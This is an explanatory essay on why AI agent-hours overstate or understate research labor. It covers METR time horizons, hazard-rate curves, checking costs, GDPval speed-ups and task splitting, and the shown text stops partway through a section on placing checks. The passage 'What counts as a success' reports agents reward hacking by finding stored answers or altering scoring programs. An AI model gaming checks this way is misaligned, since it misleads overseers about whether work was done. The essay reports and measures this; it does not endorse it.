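# How errors, checking and limited human attention reduce the research labor that AI agents supply

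## Why agent-hours are not researcher-hours

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task ends or something stops the loop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such systems, does not choose among the competing definitions of "agent", and it uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop.

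AI laboratories now use agents for machine-learning research. This research is part of AI R&D, which *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, describes as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work into six phases, taken from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analyzing the results, and communicating them.

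By Anthropic's own count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's September 2026 report for Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

A figure like this measures how many programs are running, not how much research they get done. The agents could do the work of far more than 30,000 people, since they write code quickly and run through the night, or the work of a few hundred, if most of their output is useless or nobody has time to look at it.

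The difference between agent-hours and researcher-hours matters for estimating how fast AI could advance AI research, because such estimates need research labor as an input. A laboratory can readily count the agents it runs, the hours they run, and the tokens (fragments of text) they read and write. Some forecasters don't have these counts and start instead from estimates of how many digital workers a given stock of chips could run. In either case, someone has to convert machine activity into research labor, and the forecast can depend more on that conversion than on the count.

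### Agent-hours, human-equivalent hours and effective research labor

An agent-hour is one hour of running time of one AI agent, whatever it produces. Ten agents running for one hour use ten agent-hours, the same as one agent running for ten hours. OpenAI reports the same quantity in agent-workdays, each equal to eight agent-hours. Agent-hours are convenient because a computer can log them without anyone looking at the work.

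Agent-hours can rise or fall without any change in the amount of work done. Many agents can hand parts of a job to further agents, called subagents, and Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that OpenAI's count includes them. If an agent splits a one-hour job among five subagents, and each needs an hour because they duplicate one another's work, the log records at least five agent-hours instead of one, even though the job is no bigger. Faster hardware lowers the count. If a laboratory doubles the speed of its agents and gives them the same tasks, its agent-hours fall by half, although the agents complete the same work.

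Human-equivalent hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task an agent attempts. They stay the same whether the agent takes a minute or a week. Logs don't contain them, so someone has to time people on the task or estimate how long they would take. OpenAI estimates them when it sorts the tasks its researchers give to agents into groups by length.

The number of human hours a task represents depends on who does it. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that an expert in the field can often do the same task much faster, up to ten times faster by the estimate he cites. A task that takes the generalist four hours might then take the specialist 24 minutes. Both figures can be right, but a total that mixes them has no clear meaning.

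Effective research labor is the amount of competent human research work that would yield the same usable results. Unlike the other two quantities, it depends on what the work produced. Any time that agents take from people must be subtracted, because those people could have spent it on their own research. Effective research labor is only one input to progress. Machine learning experiments also need computing power, which OpenAI names as another limit on the pace of its research, and a laboratory with plenty of labor can be short of chips.

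Agent-hours, human-equivalent hours and effective research labor can differ for the same task. Suppose an agent works from ten in the evening until eight the next morning on a task that would take a researcher four hours, and produces a program that does not work. The agent has spent ten agent-hours on a task worth four human-equivalent hours. The effective research labor is zero, and it falls below zero once someone has spent half an hour finding out that the program does not work.

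Suppose another agent gets a four-hour task and finishes it correctly in ten minutes. That is one sixth of an agent-hour and, again, four human-equivalent hours. The effective research labor is close to four hours after subtracting the time a person spent writing the instructions and looking over the result.

Measured in agent-hours, the wasted night counts for sixty times as much as the useful ten minutes. The cases also show that agent-hours can either overstate or understate the labor supplied, since one agent-hour can be worth nothing or a day or more of a researcher's time. No fixed exchange rate can therefore convert agent-hours into researcher-hours. The conversion has to be based on the tasks: how long they would take a person, how many of them come out right, and how much human effort it takes to get them done.

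### An invented laboratory

The calculations that follow all use the example of a laboratory in which 100 researchers direct 1,000 agents. Each agent makes eight one-hour attempts a day at tasks that would take a researcher four hours. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. Whether or not it succeeds, a person spends 0.25 hours giving instructions for it and 0.5 hours checking it. The numbers are invented, and are round to keep the arithmetic simple. Readers can replace any they find implausible.

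The face value of the agents' work is what it would be worth if every attempt succeeded and nobody had to spend any time on it:

1,000 agents × 8 attempts = 8,000 attempts a day

8,000 attempts × 4 hours = 32,000 human-equivalent hours a day

32,000 hours ÷ 8 hours in a working day = 4,000 researcher-days a day

At face value, then, a laboratory of 100 researchers has gained 4,000 more. Measured in running time, the same activity is 8,000 agent-hours, or 1,000 agent-workdays. So even before any discount, the new workforce could be counted as either 1,000 or 4,000. The two figures differ only because the agents in the example work four times as fast as a person.

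The calculation uses only three of the numbers in the set-up. It omits the success probability and the hours of instruction and checking, so the face value would be the same even if all 8,000 attempts failed.

The face value of 32,000 hours also assumes that four hours is how long a competent researcher at this laboratory would take. If it were instead a generalist's time, and the laboratory's own specialists needed only 24 minutes, the face value would drop to 3,200 hours even if nothing went wrong.

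The other assumption is that the tasks are worth doing. Without agents, 100 researchers doing nothing else could finish 200 four-hour tasks in a day. With agents, the laboratory attempts 8,000. It is far from obvious that the laboratory has 8,000 tasks a day that are each worth half a researcher's working day, and somebody has to think of them. A task that no one would have paid a researcher to do still counts toward the total of human-equivalent hours, but its result may be of little use.

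### Where the labor goes

Failed attempts, checking, undetected errors and limited human attention all reduce effective research labor below its face value. All four can occur in a single ordinary piece of research.

Training adjusts a model in many small steps. Suppose a researcher suspects that shrinking those steps on a different schedule toward the end would produce a better model for the same computing power, and asks an agent to test this. The agent has to change the training code, train two small models that differ only in the schedule, measure both on the same set of problems, and report which did better.

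The agent may fail in an obvious way. The changed code might crash and the agent be unable to repair it, only one of the two models might finish training, or the report might clearly compare the wrong pair of models. The laboratory has then spent agent-hours and computing power, and the researcher has learned nothing about the schedule. These failures do the least harm because they are visible, but a person or a program still has to look at the results to detect them.

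Suppose instead that the agent reports a small improvement. The researcher cannot tell from the report alone whether it is real. To find out, the researcher has to read the changed code, make sure that both models trained on the same data for the same number of steps, and perhaps train a second pair from different random starting values to see whether the difference appears again. This checking takes human time and computing power, and it delays the work. Correct reports need it as much as faulty ones, since the researcher does not know beforehand which are correct.

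Some errors remain after the check. For example, the agent might have tried the new schedule with six different settings and kept the best result, but run the old one only once, with the settings already in the code. That comparison favors the new schedule even if the change makes no difference, because the best of six tries will usually beat a single try by luck. Nothing crashes, the numbers look plausible, and the code for the two final runs is correct, so a researcher who reads only that code will approve the result.

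An undetected error can do more damage than a failed attempt, which wastes only its own hours. If people believe a false result, they may use the new schedule in a much larger and more expensive training run, and other researchers may design their next experiments around it. The loss is therefore not limited to the four hours the attempt was worth at face value.

An agent's experiment needs human attention both before and after it runs. Beforehand, someone has to choose which of many possible changes to test and write down what would count as a fair test. Afterward, someone has to judge whether a small gain in small models justifies a trial in a large one. Neither job takes long for one experiment, but agents can run fifty overnight, leaving the same researcher with fifty reports in the morning. The researcher can read a few properly and leave the rest unused, or skim all fifty and miss more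 errors.

Failures, checking and undetected errors lower the average value of an attempt, while a shortage of attention limits how many attempts count. Once people have no more hours for choosing tasks and judging results, an additional agent adds running time and very little else. The four discounts therefore should not be treated as percentages and multiplied together. They also depend on one another. A laboratory can relieve its researchers by checking less, but more of its results will then be false. A lower failure rate saves attention as well as agent-hours because researchers have fewer useless reports to read.

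### Gross and net measures

Most of the available numbers about agents are gross measures of activity, such as how many agents run and for how long, how many tokens they use, how many lines of code they write, and how many experiments they start. Effective research labor is a net quantity, so measuring it means counting results that someone has accepted or, better, results that are correct, and subtracting the human hours that went into them.

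Gross measures are popular because they are easy to collect. OpenAI says the amount of code its research teams generate is easy to gather but hard to interpret, since nobody knows how it relates to research progress. In its view, success rates on delegated tasks may be more informative, although such measures are harder to build and to test for accuracy. If output is measured in lines of code, an agent that solves a problem in 2,000 lines where 200 would do has ten times the measured output, but it leaves more code for someone to read.

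A gross measure of how long agents ran is easy to mistake for a net measure of how much research they produced. OpenAI stated that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. This figure measures total running time. Jungco read it that way and added that OpenAI had not shown a matching increase in scientific output. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output" for each day that the human researchers worked. The figure is consistent with the agents having produced three days' worth of research, more than that, or much less.

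The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides its evidence into inputs, process and outputs, which makes it harder to mistake agent-hours for researcher-hours. It counts coding agents as inputs, along with data, human labor and computing power, and improvements in what the models can do as outputs. This division is sensible, but it does not by itself give a figure for effective research labor. All the inputs together produce a better model at the end of the year, so the improvement alone does not show how much the agents contributed.

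Shares have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements, one of which is the share of AI R&D performed by AI. This share gives important information about who does the work, but it doesn't measure how much work there is. It could rise simply because agents took on many minor tasks that nobody used to bother with.

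Human-equivalent hours are a gross measure when added up over all attempts, as in the invented laboratory's 32,000 hours, but come much closer to a net measure when added up only over tasks whose results people accepted. Acceptance is a practical test because it happens at a definite moment and leaves a record. Whether a result is correct may become clear only months later, when a larger experiment fails to reproduce the gain, or never. A laboratory that carefully counts accepted results and subtracts every hour its researchers spent on them will therefore still overstate its effective research labor by the value of the wrong results it accepted and any damage they later caused.

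## How the chance of success falls as tasks get longer

In the invented laboratory, every task takes a researcher four hours, and agents succeed at 70% of their attempts. The longer the tasks, the more often they would fail. How steeply the success rate falls with task length determines how much of the face value a laboratory gets and which tasks are worth giving to agents.

### How METR measures a time horizon

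Most of the evidence comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality tests.

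METR then connects a model to tools and runs it six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores the runs, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of task length:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(T50 / t)))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, T50 is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original set of tasks. At that value, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.8. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed at 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task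 length at which its chance of success is 80%, would be about 24 minutes.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart. Naam reads the model's 80% horizon on the chart as four hours. METR warned at the same time that measurements of 50% or 80% horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs enough tasks that the model fails in order to locate the 50% point, and the original suite had no tasks longer than 16 hours. Most higher figures are extrapolations. Naam cites one by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

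Near the ceiling, the estimated horizon also depends more on how METR analyzes the data. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Horizons also changed somewhat when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task suite in January, although the new values generally fell within the earlier margins of error.

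The human timings are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while treating those timings as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Converting horizons into research labor requires their present level, which can be off by a factor of two even when the growth rate is right.

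### A constant rate of failure

METR chose the logistic curve because it fits the data, but it does not explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation, in which a task consists of many steps and the agent cannot recover from a mistake in any of them. Under this model, an agent with a 90% chance of getting through each half hour of human-equivalent work has an 81% chance of getting through one hour and a 66% chance of getting through two.

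This is a constant hazard rate: the chance of a fatal failure in the next stretch of the task, given that none has happened yet, is always the same. The resulting curve is the one for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

S(t) is the probability of completing a task of length t. Doubling the length squares the success probability, so an agent that succeeds at half of all eight-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of all 16-hour tasks. The horizon for any other success probability p follows by solving for t:

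T_p = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.322 × T50, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. A model that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

Ord found that his constant-hazard curve fit METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He did not claim that the hazard rate is exactly constant. The curve fit human results less well. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that were 1.5 hours long. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better than models at repairing their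 own earlier mistakes. The difference could also come from averaging over people of unequal ability.

In the edition of his essay that Forethought published, Ord added that if the horizons at every success level grow by the same factor, the hazard rate must have fallen by that factor throughout the task, whatever the shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon, which suggests that newer models fail less often at every stage of a task.

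### Failure rates that decline

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds one number, k, to the earlier formula:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t / T50)^k)

When k = 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate declines, so an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a formula with an additional parameter always fits at least as well. The models' values of k clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, while the human value was about 0.37.

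When k is below 1, an agent succeeds more often than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones. Under constant hazard, the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. That ratio would be 0.28 with k = 0.9 and 0.15 with k = 0.6.

The table compares these ratios with measured horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR published horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded at the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes, a value also used in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The last two columns apply the formulas to each 50% horizon.

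| Model | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | 80% horizon with constant hazard | 80% horizon with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | 27 min | 93 min | 44 min |

The constant-hazard model is too optimistic in all three cases. A k of 0.6 fits GPT-5 well, but it is too low for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and too high for Claude Opus 4.5. Taken alone, the pairs would imply a k of about 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.5. Ord had expected an unusually low k for Claude Opus 4.5 because of its pair, but the fit to all its results gave a value like that of other models. This puzzled him, and he thought the cause might be noise, since there is little data on any single model.

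Part of the problem may be the range in which these 80% horizons fall. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. All three measured 80% horizons are in that range. When success hardly changes with task length, a small difference in the success rate changes the 80% horizon a lot, so a horizon of 15 or 27 minutes is probably much less precise than it looks. The finding also means that going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

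For the invented laboratory, the choice of curve makes a modest difference for tasks of about four hours and a large one for tasks further from that length. If agents succeed at 70% of four-hour tasks, the constant-hazard model gives 91% for one-hour tasks and 24% for 16-hour tasks. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 86% and 44%. A laboratory that gave agents 16-hour tasks would therefore expect nearly twice as many successes under the Weibull curve.

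The curves differ far more at very high reliability. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fit slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A laboratory that wanted to use results without checking them would need about this level of reliability, and nobody knows how short its tasks would have to be to reach it.

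### Easy and hard tasks in one average

A declining hazard rate can result from differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, even if the agent does not become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord pointed out in 2025 that averaging over such tasks flattens the success curve even if the hazard rate is constant within each one.

Suppose half of a laboratory's tasks are hard for its agents, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The average success rate across both falls to 50% at about three hours. With a constant hazard rate and the same three-hour half-life, the 80% horizon would be 58 minutes and success on 16-hour tasks would be below 3%. In the mixture, the 80% horizon is only 40 minutes, because the hard tasks often fail even when they are short. But success on 16-hour tasks is 25%, because half of the easy ones still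 succeed. The overall hazard rate declines only because the tasks that have not yet failed are increasingly the easy ones.

METR's data contain a mixture of this kind. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate of about one half therefore depends mostly on which tasks it can do, and only partly on luck in a given attempt.

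The average curve is a poor guide to any particular task. If researchers can tell in advance which tasks suit the agents, they can assign only those and get a success rate well above the average for that length. Otherwise, a third of tasks that long will fail however often the agent tries.

### What counts as a success

An agent can get a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding stored answers or altering the program that computes the score. Researchers call this cheating or reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to look for cheating in its runs, and several people then decide how to score the suspicious ones.

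For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the treatment of cheating changed the estimated horizon more than any choice of curve discussed so far. METR's 2026 estimate of the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and only the lowest is within 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considers measurable.

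The strict count is right for effective research labor, since a result obtained by cheating is not usable. It may understate what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might have completed it properly without the shortcut. A laboratory that accepts whatever passes an automatic test in effect uses the generous count. It would then record agents as handling tasks of several weeks, even though some of the results contain no research.

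### From benchmark tasks to research

Even with cheating removed, METR's tasks are easier than most research. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a success criterion that a program can check. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole (code can pass its tests and still be unusable). The task lengths are also based on how long the tasks took people with little background knowledge of them. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would need less time.

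In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tried to test models on work closer to research. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

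These results do not give a success curve for research, but OpenAI has published something closer to one, based on tasks that its researchers gave to agents. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam uses OpenAI's data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes.

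The two October rates allow a rough check. If each rate is placed at the midpoint of its range of task lengths on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve through both points has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. A Weibull curve through the same points has an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. The agreement with Naam is only weak support, because rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone could move the logistic result to anywhere between 12 and 21 minutes, and both 80% horizons are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those the two rates describe. An 80% horizon of about 15 minutes is consistent with OpenAI's post, while one of several hours would be very hard to reconcile with it.

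The same logistic calculation applied to the March rates gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had more than doubled, while the 80% horizon had hardly changed. In METR's original data, both horizons grew at the same pace, but two points per month are weak evidence that the pattern here is different. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted.

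Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and he concludes that the charts are wrong about real work. Part of the gap exists because the benchmark estimates are based on how long tasks take METR's contractors, while the companies' figures are based on how long they take specialists. If specialists are ten times as fast, the upper end of the estimates Naam cites, the remaining gap is only about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google, which could easily come from messier tasks. If the speed difference is smaller, more of the gap would reflect work that agents cannot do reliably.

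OpenAI's low 80% horizon also reflects the mixture of tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, lists success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models. Because these rates differ so much, a single curve of success against task length for all "research" will be flat, and its 80% point will be at very short tasks even though agents do some kinds of longer work well.

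OpenAI's success rates are hard to compare over time, partly because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI cautions that they may have changed their choices as the models improved. If they chose harder tasks of the same estimated length, the rates understate the progress. The comparison also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Counting those tasks as successes would more than double the success rate, but each intervention takes some of a researcher's time.

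The invented laboratory's 70% success rate is high compared with these figures. Its four-hour tasks lie on the boundary between OpenAI's two groups, where unaided success was around 40%. At that rate, the laboratory's 8,000 daily attempts would produce 3,200 correct results instead of 5,600, and its researchers would still spend just as many hours giving instructions and checking.

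## The expected cost of a completed task

The human time needed for each correct result depends on how often agents succeed and on whether researchers respond to a failure by having an agent try again or by doing the task themselves.

### Retrying and redoing by hand

One attempt costs G for generation (running the agent), I for instruction and V for checking, and it succeeds with probability p. Suppose for now that attempts are independent, so p stays the same after a failure, and that the check is perfect, so people accept every correct result and reject every wrong one.

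Let N be the average number of attempts a researcher needs when retrying until one succeeds. The first attempt always happens. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the researcher is back at the start with another N attempts to expect:

N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, which gives N = 1/p

cost with retries = (G + I + V) / p

Erol and colleagues (2025) named this ratio "cost-of-pass", and METR (2026) discusses it in a note on ways to measure agents' ability. For each problem, Erol and colleagues also compare the ratio with the cost of a human expert and assign the problem to whichever is cheaper.

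A more cautious researcher tries the agent once and does the task by hand if the attempt fails. Writing H for the time the task takes a person:

cost with one try = G + I + V + (1 − p) × H

In the invented laboratory, I + V is 0.75 hours, p is 0.7 and H is 4 hours. Running the agent takes no human time, so G drops out when the cost is measured in human hours:

with retries: 0.75 / 0.7 = 1.07 hours per completed task

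with one try, then by hand: 0.75 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.95 hours

without agents: 4 hours

Trying once saves human time only if the total comes to less than H, which simplifies to

I + V < p × H

The left side is the human time an attempt uses, and the right side is the human time it is expected to save. The formula for retries gives the same condition. In the laboratory, 0.75 is well below 2.8, and agents would save time at any success rate above 19%. At a 40% success rate, close to what OpenAI's agents achieve on tasks of about this length, a completed task would take 1.88 hours of human time with retries and 3.15 with one try. The condition also rules out very short tasks. If instructions and checking take 45 minutes, even an agent that always succeeds would save no time on a task that a researcher could do in half an hour.

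Under these assumptions, a failure does not change p, so if the first attempt is worth making, every later one is too. This is why retrying looks much better than redoing the work by hand. In practice, an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. In the extreme case, where the laboratory's agents always succeed at 70% of tasks and never at the other 30%, a second try before the researcher takes over would raise the expected cost from 1.95 to about 2.18 hours.

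*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) measured how much this affects running costs, using records of an agent that had attempted 500 software tasks four times each. It calculated what the agent would have cost if it had stopped at the first verified success on each task. One attempt per task completed 59.7% of the tasks at about $0.70 per completion. Allowing up to four attempts completed 70.0%, but at $1.32 per completion, because the later attempts went mostly to hard tasks. Each completion added by the fourth attempt cost about $10. If all tasks had been equally hard, the average cost per completion would have stayed at about $0.70.

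Failed attempts can also cost more than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared agent set-ups on one software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run used 81,510. The formula for retries still works if G is the average over all attempts, but a laboratory that priced only its successful runs would set G too low. If p = 0.7 and a failed run costs about 2.2 times as much as a successful one, the true running cost per completed task would be 37% higher than the laboratory's estimate.

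The human part of the cost can vary in the same way. A researcher can reject a program that crashes in a minute, but a plausible wrong analysis may take longer to reject than a correct one takes to accept. Researchers can often reuse their instructions when they retry a task. If the laboratory's researchers wrote them only once per task, the cost with retries would fall from 1.07 to 0.96 hours.

### OpenAI's calculation for professional work

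*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied both formulas to work outside research. GDPval is an OpenAI test with tasks from 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. For each of 220 tasks, experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, and the model's win rate served as p. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, and a reviewer took 109 minutes to assess a model's work.

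The table gives the resulting speed-ups over an unaided professional. A value below 1 means that using the model made the work slower.

| Model | Win rate | Ignoring review and failures | One try, then by hand | Retrying until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

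GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the professionals, but after accounting for review and failures, the gain in speed was 12% with one try and 39% with retries. Review took 27% as long as the task, so a model had to win on more than about 27% of tries to save time. GPT-4o won far less often than that, and retrying with it more than doubled the time. The models' low price hardly helped either. GPT-5 reduced costs by a factor of 1.18 with one try and 1.63 with retries.

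These models are now old, and with a win rate of 70% the same formulas would give speed-ups of about 1.7x and 2.5x. But even a model that won every comparison and took no time could not exceed a speed-up of 3.7x, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing work that takes 404 minutes to do. In the invented laboratory, the corresponding limit is 5.3x.

The calculation overstates the cost of using the models in some ways. It counts every output that loses to an expert's as a failure, but when other experts rated a set of GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often called them "acceptable but subpar". Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and get faster at reviewing. The calculation also understates the cost, because it leaves out the time spent writing instructions and the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts labeled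 roughly 3% of the failures catastrophic.

### Splitting a task

Since long tasks fail more often, a laboratory can save agent time by splitting them into parts, checking each part and repeating only the ones that fail. Suppose agents have a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a constant hazard rate. A 16-hour task then succeeds with probability 0.25, so completing it takes four attempts on average, or 4 × 16 = 64 human-equivalent hours of work. If the laboratory splits the task into four 4-hour parts, each attempt at a part succeeds with probability 0.707, and completing all four takes an average of 16 / 0.707 ≈ 22.6 human-equivalent hours.

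Splitting a task into checked parts saves work because a failure destroys less of it. If an agent makes a fatal mistake near the end of an unsplit task, the laboratory loses 16 hours of work, compared with four hours when the task is split.

But splitting the task requires more checks. Four attempts at the whole task need four checks, while the four parts need 4 / 0.71, or about 5.7, because people also have to check the parts that fail. The next table extends the calculation to other numbers of parts, and to the Weibull curve with k = 0.7, where the hazard rate declines as a task goes on.

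| Checked parts | Hours attempted, constant hazard | Checks, constant hazard | Hours attempted, k = 0.7 | Checks, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4.0 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 32 | 4.0 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 5.7 | 24.5 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 20.8 | 10.4 |

With a constant hazard, cutting the task in half halves the agents' work and needs no additional checks. Going from four parts to eight saves only another 3.6 hours of attempts and requires nearly four more checks. With a declining hazard, splitting gains less, because long tasks fail less often than they would with a constant hazard.

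Whether splitting the task into four parts saves human time depends on how long each check takes. If instruction and checking take 0.75 hours per attempt for both the 16-hour task and a four-hour part, the whole task takes 3 human hours and the four parts take 4.2. With a constant hazard, splitting saves time once an attempt at the whole task needs more than 1.4 times as much human time as an attempt at one part. With k = 0.7, the threshold is about twice as much. A reader who has to follow all 16 hours of work will often need more than twice as much time, but a single decisive test of the final result may not.

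Cutting the task into parts helps only if the work is checked between them. Suppose the laboratory cuts the task into four parts but lets an agent run them one after another without checks. All four have to succeed, and with a constant hazard the chance of that is 0.71⁴ = 0.25, the same as for the uncut task. The agent can still build on an undetected mistake in one part, and the mistake ruins the result just as it would have before.

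With k = 0.7, each unchecked part succeeds with probability 0.65, so all four succeed only 18% of the time, compared with 32% for the whole task. Under a declining hazard, the agent is most likely to fail in the first hours of a task, and splitting the task makes it go through them four times. This assumes that the hazard resets with each part, for instance because a new agent has to learn its way around the code. If the hazard declines only because some tasks are easy and others hard, the parts of an easy task will probably be easy too, and unchecked splitting would not lower the chance of success.

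Both calculations also assume that the parts fit together. Many research tasks do not divide neatly, and someone has to write instructions for each part and make sure its output is what the next part needs.

### Where to place the checks

Some intermediate results in a real project are easier to check than others, so the checks should not simply come at equal intervals. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to analyze where to place checks in a job whose steps have a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, give it to AI and check the output, or let AI run several steps in a row (a "chain") and check only the last one. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain.

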